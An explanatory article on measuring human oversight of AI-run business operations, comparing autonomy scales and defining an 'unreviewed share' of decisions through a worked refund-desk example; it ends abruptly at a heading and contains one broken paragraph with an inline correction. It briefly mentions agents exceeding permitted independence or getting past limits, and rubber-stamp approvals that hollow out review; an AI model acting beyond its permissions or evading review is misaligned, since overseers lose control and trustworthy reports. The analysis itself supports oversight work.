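# Measuring how much human involvement an AI-run operation has

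## What counts as human involvement in an operation run by AI

Human involvement in an operation run by artificial intelligence (AI) means people setting its aims, doing some of its work, checking its decisions or approving them. Companies use AI to answer customers, pay refunds and write software, and they describe these operations with phrases such as "fully automated" or "human in the loop". Investors, customers and regulators act on those phrases, which can overstate or understate how much people are involved.

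A company may sell a service as automated while people do the work behind it. It does this mostly to raise money, because investors will pay more for a business that can grow without hiring. US prosecutors allege that the shopping app Nate, which raised $40 million on the premise of its AI, ran on human labour, according to CBS News' *Former nate CEO who used human workers instead of AI*. Its former chief executive denies the charges, as MLex reported in *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025).

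The opposite misstatement is to call a decision human because a person approved it without reading it. The benefit to the operator is mostly legal. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, which tries to clarify the vocabulary of human involvement, Baum and Laux (2026) point out that a perfunctory human step can be enough to take a decision outside that wording. Recording a name for every approval also gives the operator someone to hold responsible when a decision goes wrong.

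### One refund, from message to payment

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that an $80 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The shop uses an AI agent to handle such requests, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions. Companies define the term differently. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* limits it to systems in which a language model controls the workflow, which excludes simple chatbots. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) applies it to any AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. The shop's system is an agent under both definitions.

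The agent looks up the order, compares the delivery date with the returns policy, examines the customer's photograph, instructs the payment system to return $80 and emails the customer. A decision is a choice that commits the operation to something, and these five actions involve only one, the decision to pay the refund. Refusing would also have been a decision, even though it would have produced no payment. Anyone counting human involvement has to distinguish actions from decisions, because a shop whose staff approve every database lookup could report hundreds of human approvals a day and still pay every refund without human review.

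Now the shop wants a person to approve payments. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a page of documentation for developers, describes software that can do this. When the agent reaches the payment step, the software records an interruption instead of paying, saves the state of the run, waits for an answer and then resumes from the same point. The shop decides whether a human gives that answer. The documentation describes human review as a pause in which "a person or policy" can approve or reject the action, and its sample program, which cancels a customer's order, approves every pending request automatically. Sample code is meant to be replaced, but a shop that kept this code would log approvals that no person had given.

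Nominal review requires more than that log. A person must have seen the decision before it took effect and been able to stop it. A clerk who gets a box reading "Refund $80?" and clicks yes has done a nominal review. Substantive review means that the person examined the decision with the information, time and authority needed to change it. For the kettle refund, the clerk must be able to open the photograph and the order record, spend long enough on them and refuse the refund without asking anyone. Approvals given in seconds suggest that the clerk didn't spend long enough.

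The information condition is the easiest of these to get wrong. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form their own judgment alongside a system from people whose judgment depends on it. Their test is whether the person could have reached the same judgment independently. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary, "crack visible, claim valid", cannot tell whether the agent misread the photograph.

Adding more approvals does not bring more scrutiny either. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, warns in *Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that sending every agent action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals, and recommends pausing only for decisions where human judgment changes the outcome. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe the same problem as "approval fatigue" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Users who must keep approving prompts stop paying close attention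 to them. If that is right, a shop that starts requiring human approval for every refund can end up with less substantive review than before.

### Four things people do

People can do four things in an operation run by AI. They set its direction, as a manager does by writing the returns policy. They carry out work, such as reading messages and looking up orders. They review work for mistakes. And they authorise consequential steps, such as any refund above $500. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses these four to define the point at which AI companies will have handed over their research entirely, when AI agents develop their own successors "without any human direction, execution, review, or authorization".

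Review and authorisation can happen separately, but they are easy to confuse because a single click often does both. For example, a quality team may review refunds without the power to stop them, and a finance director may authorise a batch of payments without reading them.

An operation can be heavily automated in one of these respects and human in another. In the AI companies that Pistillo and colleagues describe, agents do most of the execution (over 90% of the code merged at Anthropic) and people review less than 0.01% of what the agents do, but people still set the higher-level direction and make the consequential go/no-go decisions. The question of whether such a company is "run by AI" is therefore only useful when asked about a specific role.

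*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, describes an AI system at ExxonMobil that supports oil-field engineers who review some 20,000 field reports a year. The system queries databases, reads equipment drawings and recommends findings. The engineers make every consequential decision and carry it out themselves.

### Before, during and after

People can review an AI agent's actions before, during or after they happen. If the agent issues refunds, a clerk may have to review each one before the money is sent. A supervisor may instead watch the refunds as the agent issues them and be able to halt it, or an auditor may check a sample of the previous week's refunds. The auditor might find that the agent has been refunding customers for kettles they dropped and correct its instructions, but by then the money has already been paid out.

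Baum and Laux distinguish these cases by whether a person can step in before the decision takes effect, not by how many hours pass. If the shop holds all its refunds until a clerk has gone through them at six in the evening, the clerk is reviewing them before the fact, however slowly. A supervisor watching a live screen for a payment system that settles in a tenth of a second can only review payments after the fact.

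Later checking is still useful. A clerk who sees refunds one at a time may never notice a fault in the returns policy that is obvious across a thousand of them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report on a particular patient, from systemic oversight, in which people redesign or retrain the system, or change the work around it, to prevent future harm. It also adds a compliance layer for enforcing legal and contractual obligations.

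Baum and Laux define a person as *in the loop* when the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, and *on the loop* when the process runs by default but the person can prevent, change or override the result. They compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. For example, a clerk is in the loop if a kettle refund waits for the clerk's approval, and on the loop if the refund goes out after ten minutes unless the clerk objects.

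The difference can depend on one software setting. If an approval request is treated as approved when nobody answers within an hour, the gate has become a switch, and the shop's claim to have a human in the loop is false for every refund that timed out. For sensitive cybersecurity work, OpenAI's documentation recommends the opposite setting, so that an action fails if the review times out.

*Out of the loop* should mean that no person could have affected the decision before it took effect. This definition is stricter than Baum and Laux's. They count the Monday auditor as on the loop because the audit changes how the process runs from then on. That is reasonable for describing the process, but it would be misleading in a count of individual decisions, because the auditor arrived too late to affect any refund in the sample.

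All three phrases also have other meanings. Mitchell and colleagues trace "human in the loop" to several separate traditions. In aviation and weapons, the phrase refers to someone who prevents harm or authorises an action. In machine learning, it can refer to someone whose feedback or labels help train the system, and who may never see a refund. Researchers on automation use "out of the loop" for an operator who has lost track of what the machine is doing. A clerk who has lost track by the four-hundredth approval of the day can still be in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition.

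A payment record cannot distinguish a refund that a supervisor watched closely and rightly left alone from one that nobody watched. Baum and Laux argue that the supervision still matters, since the supervisor would have objected to a bad refund, and they are surely right. The workable rule is to count a supervised refund as reviewed only if somebody saw that particular refund before it took effect and could have stopped it.

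### What a system can do, may do and does

Capability is what a system could do if left alone, and permission is what its operator allows. Zheng and colleagues grade the two on separate five-step scales and show that they differ in practice. One of their systems can find gaps in drilling data, diagnose the cause and launch repairs by itself, but ExxonMobil has a person approve the consequential steps because an ungoverned repair job can corrupt other data systems downstream. The company also limits its oil-field assistant to giving advice, although the assistant could do more, partly because nobody can undo a sizing mistake once the equipment is down a well.

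Permission belongs to a setting as much as to a machine. *ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for robots, gives the example of *ARC* (2026)|

(Correction: the paragraph just above broke off with a faulty source marker. Delete it and use the one that follows.)

Permission to act independently depends on the setting as well as the machine. *ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for robots, points out that a system capable of running a warehouse on its own does not thereby have authority to work as independently in a care home. Permission also needs something to enforce it. According to *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), written instructions may steer an agent's behaviour but do not by themselves create an enforceable limit. If a shop tells its agent never to refund more than $100 but connects it to a payment tool with no ceiling, the agent can still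 issue larger refunds.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, likewise treat autonomy as a choice that developers make separately from capability. They define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to act without its user's involvement. The user's actual involvement may differ from what was designed. Their "user" may also be another AI, so an agent that consults its user at every turn may never consult a human.

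Use is what happens once the system is running. Anthropic treats autonomy as emerging from a deployment and shaped by the model, the product and the person supervising. Its records from late 2025 and early 2026 suggested that models could handle more independence than they exercised. An agent can act with less independence than it is permitted, as when a cautious clerk handles refunds that the agent was allowed to pay. It can also act with more, because staff switch approvals off or the agent gets past a limit. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose every instance in which an agent made a decision reserved for people.

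The unreviewed share is the fraction of decisions that took effect with no prior human review. It measures only how the AI is used, so it can't be determined from a capability test or a policy document. Even a shop with a strict refund policy has an unreviewed share of 100% for refunds issued after someone turns off the approval step.

### Declared and verified autonomy

Most figures about use come from the operator. Declared autonomy is what an operator says about human involvement, and verified autonomy is what an outsider has confirmed from evidence. An operator can overstate autonomy by secretly running a service on human labour, or understate it by counting unread approvals as human decisions. Pistillo and colleagues find that disclosure by the leading AI companies is voluntary and sporadic, with each company choosing its own metrics, and they call for independent or government assessors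 to examine the reports. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose that a third party issue certificates of autonomy.

Verifying human involvement requires access to the whole operation, which even the supplier of the underlying model may lack. Anthropic warns that an agent that looks autonomous in the company's records may have human review at a later stage that the company cannot see. When Anthropic checked its automated classifications by hand, it also found that some had identified human involvement where there was none.

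The shop can keep better evidence. AWS recommends logging each approval with its time and the reviewer's identity, which would let an auditor confirm that a named account approved the kettle refund before the money was sent. To confirm that the clerk reviewed the refund in substance, the auditor would also need to know what was on the clerk's screen and whether the clerk would have stopped a wrong refund.

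## Scales that grade how autonomous a system is

An autonomy level is a grade on an ordered scale that describes how work is split between a person and a system. To assign one, a grader uses a description of the work to identify who does each part, then picks the level whose definition fits best. One scale grades the role of the agent's user, another measures how much of a task the AI completes, and a third measures how much human help the task needs. Two graders using different scales can therefore give the same refund desk different numbers without either making a mistake.

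### Undersea robots and cars

Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 review of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels of automation. As Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens worded the scale in 2000, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 up, the computer acts without consulting the person. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only when its program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

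A shop that starts treating unanswered approval requests as approved moves from level 5 to level 6.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also thought one number was too coarse. They divided a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it) and graded each stage separately. Suppose an agent handles the refund for the cracked kettle, but a clerk must approve it. The agent looks up the order and examines the photograph on its own, so the first two stages get high grades. The third gets a middle grade because the agent suggests the refund and the clerk approves it. The fourth gets a high grade because software sends the money. A single overall grade would hide that a person is involved only at the third stage.

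Most later scales went back to a single number. The best known is the scale for cars in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an association of engineers. It has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The level depends on who drives, who takes over when something fails, and in what conditions the system can operate. Up to level 2, the human driver does at least part of the driving. At level 3, the system does all of it, but a person must be ready to take over. At level 4, the system handles its own failures within limited conditions, and at level 5 it does so in all conditions.

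Two of the standard's rules are useful well beyond cars. The first is that the level applies to the feature in use rather than to the vehicle, so one car can change level several times in a trip. The second is that the design determines a person's role, regardless of what they actually do. For example, a driver who stops watching the road while using level 1 cruise control still has the role of driver.

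### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang adapt the idea to AI agents in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They grade an agent by its user's role and list the controls a design must include at each level.

| Level and user's role | Who does what | Controls the design must include | Examples as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The user plans and directs. The agent helps on request and leaves matters of preference to the user. | Planning by the user; the user invokes or approves actions beforehand | Microsoft Copilot |
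| L2, collaborator | Both plan, delegate and do tasks. The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any point. | Transfer of control in both directions; a shared view of progress | OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser |
| L3, consultant | The agent plans and does most tasks, and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user requests changes instead of taking over. | Ways to collect detailed feedback, beyond a yes or no | Gemini Deep Research |
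| L4, approver | The agent involves the user only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs approval. | Approval requests for consequential actions; conditions that the user can set | Devin, a coding agent |
| L5, observer | The agent plans and does everything. The user can read its activity logs. | An emergency off switch | Voyager, which plays Minecraft |

Feng, McDonald and Zhang illustrate the levels with a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level. At L1 the user searches for reports, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page when asked. At L2 the user and the agent divide up a plan, and when the agent meets a paywall the user decides whether the article is worth getting. At L3 the agent drafts the plan and carries it out, asking the user along the way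 which parts of the literature to examine more closely. At L4 the agent shows the user its plan without asking for comments, and interrupts only when it needs something like a password. At L5 the user sends the request and gets back a finished report with figures.

The line between L3 and L4 is the hardest to apply because both kinds of agent stop to ask questions. They differ in how much the user's answer can contribute. An L3 agent may ask what the user wants from the final report, while an L4 agent has already chosen bullet points with key takeaways and asks the user to approve that format. If the user says no, the L4 agent offers other formats to pick from.

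### Rating tasks instead of systems

The user's role is a property of an agent. Other scales grade a task, so that one system can get many grades. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) does this for the work of AI companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, wanted to know how close AI is to doing AI research by itself. It listed more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for problems, and rated how far current AI automates each one:

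- 0, not used: AI adds nothing.
- 1, marginal: AI is occasionally handy for lookups, brainstorming or polishing text, but the work itself doesn't change.
- 2, assists: AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything.
- 3, collaborates: AI does large chunks under close direction. A person makes the calls and puts the pieces together.
- 4, leads: AI completes most of the task from a high-level request. A person supervises, corrects its course and approves the outputs.
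- 5, autonomous: AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement.

The rubric is easy to use, and Anthropic has since applied it to its own research. But it combines human direction, execution and review into a single number, as if they always changed together. An AI that does one small part of a task, with nobody checking that part, fits none of the six descriptions.

The Human Agency Scale has five levels and, unlike the driving levels, puts more human involvement at the top. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a counterpart to those levels, which it describes as "AI-first". At H1, the AI agent handles the task entirely on its own. At H2, it needs minimal human input to perform at its best. At H3, the human and the agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone. At H4, the agent needs human input to complete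 the task successfully, and at H5 it can't function without continuous human involvement. No level is inherently better than another. The paper recommends automating tasks at H1 and H2, and using tools that support a human worker for the rest.

These statements describe what a task needs, which a log of who did what can't establish. Shao and colleagues instead surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations, asking for each of their tasks how much collaboration with an AI system "would be needed to complete this task effectively", and asked 52 AI experts to judge what was feasible. H3 was the dominant answer from workers in 45.2% of occupations. The study reports the workers' answers as the level they *desire*, which isn't quite the same as the level a task needs. A worker might enjoy a task and want to keep it while admitting that an AI could do it alone. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*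 (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later applied the scale to some 250,000 chatbot conversations to describe how much control users kept. A grade of H4 can therefore describe what a task needs, what a worker wants or what a user did, depending on the study.

### Three grades for one refund desk

The shop's refund desk might receive 1,000 claims a week. The agent settles the 950 claims of up to $500 on its own. For the other 50, it proposes an answer and waits for a clerk to approve it. If every approval counts as review, even a nominal one, the share of decisions made without review is 95%.

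A grader has to decide who the user is before placing the desk on this scale. Feng, McDonald and Zhang define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which here is the customer with the broken kettle. The customer can't approve a payment or stop the agent, so on a literal reading the desk is at L5. That seems unhelpful, because the definition suits a person who hands an agent their own work better than it suits a business whose agent deals with strangers. If the shop is the user instead, the desk is at L4, since the shop has set a condition for approval and the agent involves staff only when a claim meets it.

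Small refund claims rate 5 on Epoch AI's rubric, and large ones rate 4. Someone who had to give a single rating to "settle refund claims" would probably choose 5, since 19 claims in 20 involve no staff.

A grader can't apply the Human Agency Scale from this description, because it doesn't include how the agent would perform without the clerk. If the agent's answers on large claims are nearly always right, the desk is at H1 or H2. If the agent regularly misreads photographs of expensive goods, large claims are at H4, because it needs human input to get them right.

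Now suppose the shop changes one rule, and a clerk must approve every claim.

| | Clerk approves claims above $500 | Clerk approves every claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed share (decisions, nominal review) | 95% | 0% |
| Feng, McDonald and Zhang, with the shop as user | L4 | L4 |
| Epoch AI | 5 | 4 |
| Human Agency Scale, if the agent is rarely wrong | H1 or H2 | H1 or H2 |

The unreviewed share has fallen from nearly everything to nothing, but two of the three grades are unchanged. The user is still an approver. One could argue for L1 because users at that level also approve actions beforehand, but they do the planning too, and the clerk does none. The Human Agency grade is the same because a new office rule doesn't change what the task needs. Only Epoch AI's rating changes, by one point, and it would change by the same amount if the clerk approved all 1,000 claims without reading them.

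A level number is even less informative when the scale isn't named, because the same number means different things on different scales. A level 3 car drives itself while a person stands by. A level 3 agent in the scheme of Feng, McDonald and Zhang does most of the work and asks for advice, whereas a rating of 3 from Epoch AI means that a person still directs the AI closely. H3 means an equal partnership. Level names can also be ambiguous. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares three scales for agents, two of which use the name "consultant". The consultant is the AI in the scale by Morris and colleagues, where it speaks only when a person calls on it, but the human in the scale by Feng, McDonald and Zhang. Morris and colleagues also reserve the word "agent" for their top level, fully autonomous AI, which would exclude most of the products that companies now sell as agents.

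### Grading a system from its code

All of these grades depend on someone's description of the work, often the company's. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) propose inspecting the system's orchestration code instead. This code passes text in and out of the language model, connects the model to tools and determines when the system stops to ask a person. The inspection doesn't require running the agent, so it costs little and the agent can't do any damage during it.

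The method grades five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy. Two concern impact: the actions the agents can take and the environment they run in. Three concern oversight: whether exchanges between agents have a fixed limit, when the agents consult a person, and whether anyone can observe what they are doing. For each attribute, the grader looks for particular settings. The pilot study covered applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for systems of several agents. Each AutoGen agent has a setting called "human_input_mode". If it is "always", the agent asks for human input after every step and gets the lower autonomy grade. If it is "terminate", the agent consults a person only about stopping and gets the middle grade. If it is "never", the agent gets the higher autonomy grade.

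Three researchers scored ten applications this way and then reached a consensus. Seven of the ten got the highest autonomy grade for human involvement, and eight let agents run arbitrary code. The researchers' agreement before consensus was substantial, at 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement was about the same for human involvement (0.65) but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add custom tools that don't appear in the framework's settings.

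In the pilot, most developers kept AutoGen's default oversight settings, although one application, Composio, consistently overrode the default that keeps an agent's code inside a protected container. If developers elsewhere also tend to keep the defaults, the people who write a framework have a good deal of influence over how much human involvement there is in the products others build with it.

The settings show much less about people. An AutoGen agent set to "always" can still carry on after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply, so the lowest autonomy grade doesn't guarantee that anyone answered. A system can also have one agent that talks to a person while many others are set to "never". Cihon and colleagues found this arrangement in two of their applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG. In the consensus scores, Dream Team has the highest autonomy grade for human involvement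 and GraphRAG the lowest. Such different grades for systems with such similar descriptions suggest that a three-point scale has too few levels, although the person may have been a fallback in one system and the main source of input in the other.

The method also counts consultations without weighing how much each one matters. Cihon and colleagues compare an agent that asks for approval only after trying several ways of finding information with one that asks after every mouse click. They don't say which is more autonomous, and suggest that it depends on what the approvals are for. The code doesn't show whether the people consulted are competent, how the agent adapts to their answers, or how it behaves in circumstances the developer didn't foresee.

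An inspection of the refund desk's code could show that the payment step waits for an answer on claims above $500, or that a leftover line of sample code approves them automatically. It couldn't show whether the clerk opened the photograph. Inspecting code is therefore more useful for disproving a claim of human approval than for supporting one. Even to disprove one, the inspector needs access to all the code, since a shop might put its approval step in the payment system instead of the agent.

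Feng, McDonald and Zhang object that code doesn't capture the interaction between user and agent, and they propose an "assisted evaluation" that does. The agent attempts a set of tasks with a person or another AI available to help. In the first round the helper does nothing, and if the agent reaches a chosen success rate *T*, it is graded L5. If not, the helper approves and rejects actions, as at L4, then offers advice, as at L3, and so on down until the agent reaches *T* and is graded at that level.

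This is closer to observing behaviour, but the result depends on *T*. Suppose the refund agent decides 92% of test claims correctly alone and 97% when a clerk can reject its answers. It is at L5 if *T* is 90% but at L4 if *T* is 95%, with no change to its design. The test mixes how good an agent is with how much independence its developers gave it, which Feng, McDonald and Zhang want to keep separate. It also requires up to five rounds of testing for one grade, and it tests the agent with an attentive helper, while a real clerk may be less attentive late in a shift.

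### Why an average level means little

Averaging the grades for an operation's tasks can give a grade that describes none of them. Suppose a shop uses Epoch AI's rubric and rates refund payments 5, order tracking 5, complaints 2 and writing the returns policy 0. The mean is 3, "collaborates".

A deeper problem is that the levels are ordered categories. Level 4 is more automated than 3, and 3 more than 2, but the two steps may not be the same size, and taking a mean assumes that they are. Suppose shop A has two tasks, at levels 1 and 5, and shop B has two, at levels 2 and 3. A has the higher mean, 3 against 2.5. But someone might reasonably think that the step from "marginal" to "assists" is three times as big as any other, because that is where AI starts to make a real difference to the work. If the levels are renumbered 0, 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7 to reflect this, their order stays the same, but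 A's mean becomes 4 and B's becomes 4.5. The shop that ranks as more automated therefore depends on how the levels are numbered, and the rubric gives no basis for choosing between these numberings.

Researchers still average levels. Shao and colleagues took the mean of workers' answers for each task. A mean of 3 might come from workers who all think the task needs an equal partnership, or from a group in which half think it needs no human and half think it can't be done without one, and those two groups would need different products. The mean may still be useful for roughly sorting 844 tasks, as long as nobody reads much into a difference of a few tenths.

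Counting tasks avoids the problem, because a company can report how many sit at each level, or what fraction are at 4 or above, without assuming anything about the size of the steps. Epoch AI suggests tracking the fraction of tasks that AI automates. But that fraction depends on how finely someone has divided the work. Epoch AI split a task whenever it thought AI would automate the parts at very different times. If the shop splits "order tracking" into five tasks, all at level 5, the automated fraction rises from two tasks in four to six in eight, even though the staff do the same work as before.

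The grades that go into any such count are not very reliable. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective". In the study by Shao and colleagues, experts' agreement on the Human Agency level of a task was only 0.511, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A company that rates itself has the same room for judgment and a reason to choose the grade that suits it. Similarly, US guidance from 2016 made carmakers responsible for determining their own systems' levels, according to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*. The road safety regulator would review the level and tell the manufacturer if it disagreed.

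### A level as a design choice

Someone who builds agents could fairly reply that most of this criticism misses the purpose of a level. Feng, McDonald and Zhang want developers to choose a level deliberately instead of letting autonomy rise by default as models improve. They don't offer their levels as a way to measure what happens in a refund department. SAE International likewise calls the driving levels "descriptive rather than normative" in *Automated Driving*, its summary of the standard.

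Levels do this job well because each one comes with a list of controls to build. L2 requires a way for the user to take over, for example, and L4 requires the team to define which actions are consequential. The right level also depends on the work. L1 suits expert tasks in which a mistake is serious and someone must answer for it. L4 suits a stream of small, low-stakes decisions, such as refunds on kettles. L5 is easiest to justify in a closed environment where the agent's mistakes can't affect anything outside it. Organisations can also attach rules to the levels. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts these five levels and requires stricter governance as the level rises. If a third party certifies the highest level at which an agent may operate, other developers know how much autonomy it may have when they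 connect to it.

Defining roles by how a system is designed also makes sense when the purpose is to assign responsibility. An inattentive driver should still count as the driver, because otherwise people could escape a duty by neglecting it.

The same rule makes a level poor evidence of what people do. A clerk who approves every claim without reading it is still the approver that an L4 design calls for. Feng, McDonald and Zhang list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open questions for L4. They also point out that if an L4 agent needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous, its risks are similar to those of an L5 agent, which needs no approval.

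A declared level puts some limits on the unreviewed share. At L5 nobody can intervene except by switching the agent off, so the share is 100% by design. At L1 it should be close to zero for the actions the agent takes, as long as the user is a person, not another AI. At L4 it can be almost anything, because it depends on which actions need approval and how often they come up. Outsiders learn very little from a company's claim that its agent works at L4 unless the company also publishes those conditions and the number of decisions that met them.

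## Calculating the share of decisions made without human review

A company that knows which of its AI's decisions a person reviewed beforehand can calculate the unreviewed share, U, with one formula:

U = 1 − Σwᵢrᵢ / Σwᵢ

The letter i stands for any one decision in the period. The value rᵢ is 1 if a person reviewed that decision before it took effect and 0 if nobody did. The weight wᵢ is how much the decision counts, and Σ means adding up over all the decisions. The fraction is the reviewed share, and U is the unreviewed share. U is a share of the number of decisions if every weight is 1, or of the total money at stake if each decision is weighted by its dollar amount.

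The share is easy to calculate once someone has chosen a unit, a weight and a definition of review. Those choices can change the result from 55% to over 99% for the same month's work.

### One month in an AI-run shop

Suppose AI agents now run the whole shop, ordering stock, setting discounts and settling refunds. In one month they make 200,000 tool calls (requests to other software, such as to look up an order or send a payment) and 10,000 binding decisions worth $500,000 in total. The approval software shows a manager 1,000 of these decisions before they take effect. The manager approves 900 without reading them and examines the other 100, which are mostly large stock orders and worth $200,000 in total.

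| Unit counted | Unreviewed share (nominal review counts) | Unreviewed share (only substantive review counts) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 99.5% | 99.95% |
| Decisions | 90% | 99% |
| Dollars | about 55% | 60% |

The manager's 1,000 approvals covered 0.5% of the 200,000 tool calls and 10% of the 10,000 decisions. If only substantive review counts, the manager reviewed 1% of the decisions but 40% of the money. If every approval counts, about 55% of the money had no human review. That estimate assumes that the 900 decisions the manager approved without examining were typical of all the unexamined decisions, which average about $30. The 900 would then be worth about $27,000, and the manager would have approved $227,000 of the $500,000.

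All six figures are accurate, so the shop could tell investors that its AI is 99.5% autonomous and tell a regulator that a manager examines 40% of its spending. Readers wouldn't know that both statements describe the same month unless the shop gave the unit and the kind of review with each.

### Choosing the unit

Tool calls make a poor unit because their number depends on how the software works. If engineers change the agents to make 400,000 calls for the same decisions, the unreviewed share by tool call rises to 99.75%, although nobody's job has changed. It is also unclear which calls a review covers. The shop's agents make an average of 20 calls per decision, and the table counts only the call that carried out each approved decision as reviewed. If approving a decision also counts as reviewing the 19 calls that led to it, the unreviewed share by tool call falls to 90%.

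Decisions are a better unit, but someone has to define what counts as one decision. A stock order for forty products could count as one or forty, and either is defensible as long as the shop applies the same rule to everything. If a shop counts reviewed orders by product and unreviewed orders by supplier, approving one forty-product order adds forty reviewed decisions, while the same order placed with one supplier without review adds only one. The shop would then understate the share of decisions made without human review.

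The count also has to include refusals. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 decisions were refusals and the manager reviewed none of them. If the shop counted only payments, it would leave out every customer whose claim the AI rejected without review. It would report 1,000 reviewed decisions out of 8,000, and its unreviewed share would fall from 90% to 87.5%.

Researchers sometimes calculate the unreviewed share under another name. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding whether a company can rely on an agent for a given kind of work. It defines "autonomous coverage" as the fraction of cases that the company accepts without review, which is the unreviewed share counted by case, with every case weighted equally. The human-review rate is 1 minus this coverage.

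Their results also show that the unreviewed share is not a measure of skill. In a test on audits of patient records, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases by itself and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. The agents stated how confident they were in each answer, and people reviewed the answers with low confidence. To reach a target of 76% with this help, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, which left unreviewed shares of 60.8% and 70.4%. An agent whose confidence better predicts its mistakes needs less review, even if it makes just as many.

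### Choosing the weights

A plain count gives a $2,000 stock order and a $5 discount the same weight. Weighting decisions by dollar value corrects this, but then a few large decisions can dominate the result. If the manager had also reviewed a $500,000 lease that month, the unreviewed share by value would have dropped from 60% to 30%, even if the shop had handled everything else the same way.

The natural weight for a refused refund is the amount the customer claimed. If the shop uses the amount it paid out, every refusal has a weight of zero, and the agents could refuse every claim without affecting the figure.

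Money is also a poor measure of some kinds of harm. Closing a customer's account over suspected fraud may cost the shop $30 in lost sales but harm the customer a good deal more. Chatrath and colleagues' basic method has a similar problem because it treats every failure alike, so they allow a separate limit on the risk of severe failures for work in which some are much worse than others. A shop can similarly publish the unreviewed share by count and by value, and list account closures and other serious decisions on a separate line.

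Whoever calculates the figure should commit to the unit and the weights before seeing the results. Otherwise, a company can calculate all six figures in the table and publish the one it likes best. Chatrath and colleagues require the same commitment for the rule that decides which cases go to a person. Evaluators set the rule using one group of cases and test it on another. If they change the rule after seeing the test results, they need fresh cases.

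### Choosing what counts as review

Setting rᵢ for substantive review requires a stricter test than for nominal review, such as whether the manager opened the supporting documents. Every decision that passes the stricter test also passes the looser one, so the unreviewed share cannot fall when nominal reviews stop counting. The shop should publish both figures, because the gap between them shows how much of the review was nominal. Here the unreviewed share by decision is 90% with nominal reviews counted and 99% without them, so nine in ten of the manager's approvals were only clicks. Neither figure includes a detection rate, so they don't show whether the manager would have caught a mistake.

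A person may also review part of a decision. If they checked three of the ten things that mattered, work on peer review suggests that an rᵢ of 0.3 would be misleading. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) divided the assessment of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. They had an AI rate all ten, added human judgments on only some of them, and used the combination to predict the average score that reviewers had given each paper, for up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. With human judgments on the three most useful aspects, the predictions were about as accurate as with human judgments on all ten.

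So three checks out of ten can be worth far more than 30% of a full review, or presumably far less, depending on which three they are. But Tan and colleagues extracted the human judgments from existing reviews by people who had assessed the whole paper. Someone who looked at only three aspects might have judged even those differently. It is simpler to keep rᵢ at 0 or 1 and state which parts a person must check. For a refund, these might be the photograph and the amount.

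### Batches and standing rules

A manager may approve many decisions at once. If the screen lists 300 refunds with their amounts and lets the manager strike out any of them, all 300 have had nominal review. If it shows only "300 refunds, total $9,000", the manager has reviewed the decision to release the batch but none of the individual refunds. In both cases, only the refunds that the manager opened and examined have had substantive review.

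Approving a standing rule should not count as reviewing every decision made under it. Suppose the manager approves a rule that the shop will refund any claim under $50 if a photograph shows damage, and the agents then pay 4,000 refunds under it. If the manager's approval meant that all 4,000 refunds were reviewed, every company's unreviewed share would be zero, because every agent works under instructions that some person approved.

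The shop has a point about some rules. A manager who orders a refund for every parcel that is 30 days late has in effect decided all those cases, and the software only carries out the decision. The damage rule is different because an agent still has to judge whether the photograph shows damage, and it can be wrong. It would be reasonable to count decisions under both rules as unreviewed, since nobody looked at the individual cases, and to publish separately how many followed from a rule that left nothing to judge.

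### Choosing the period

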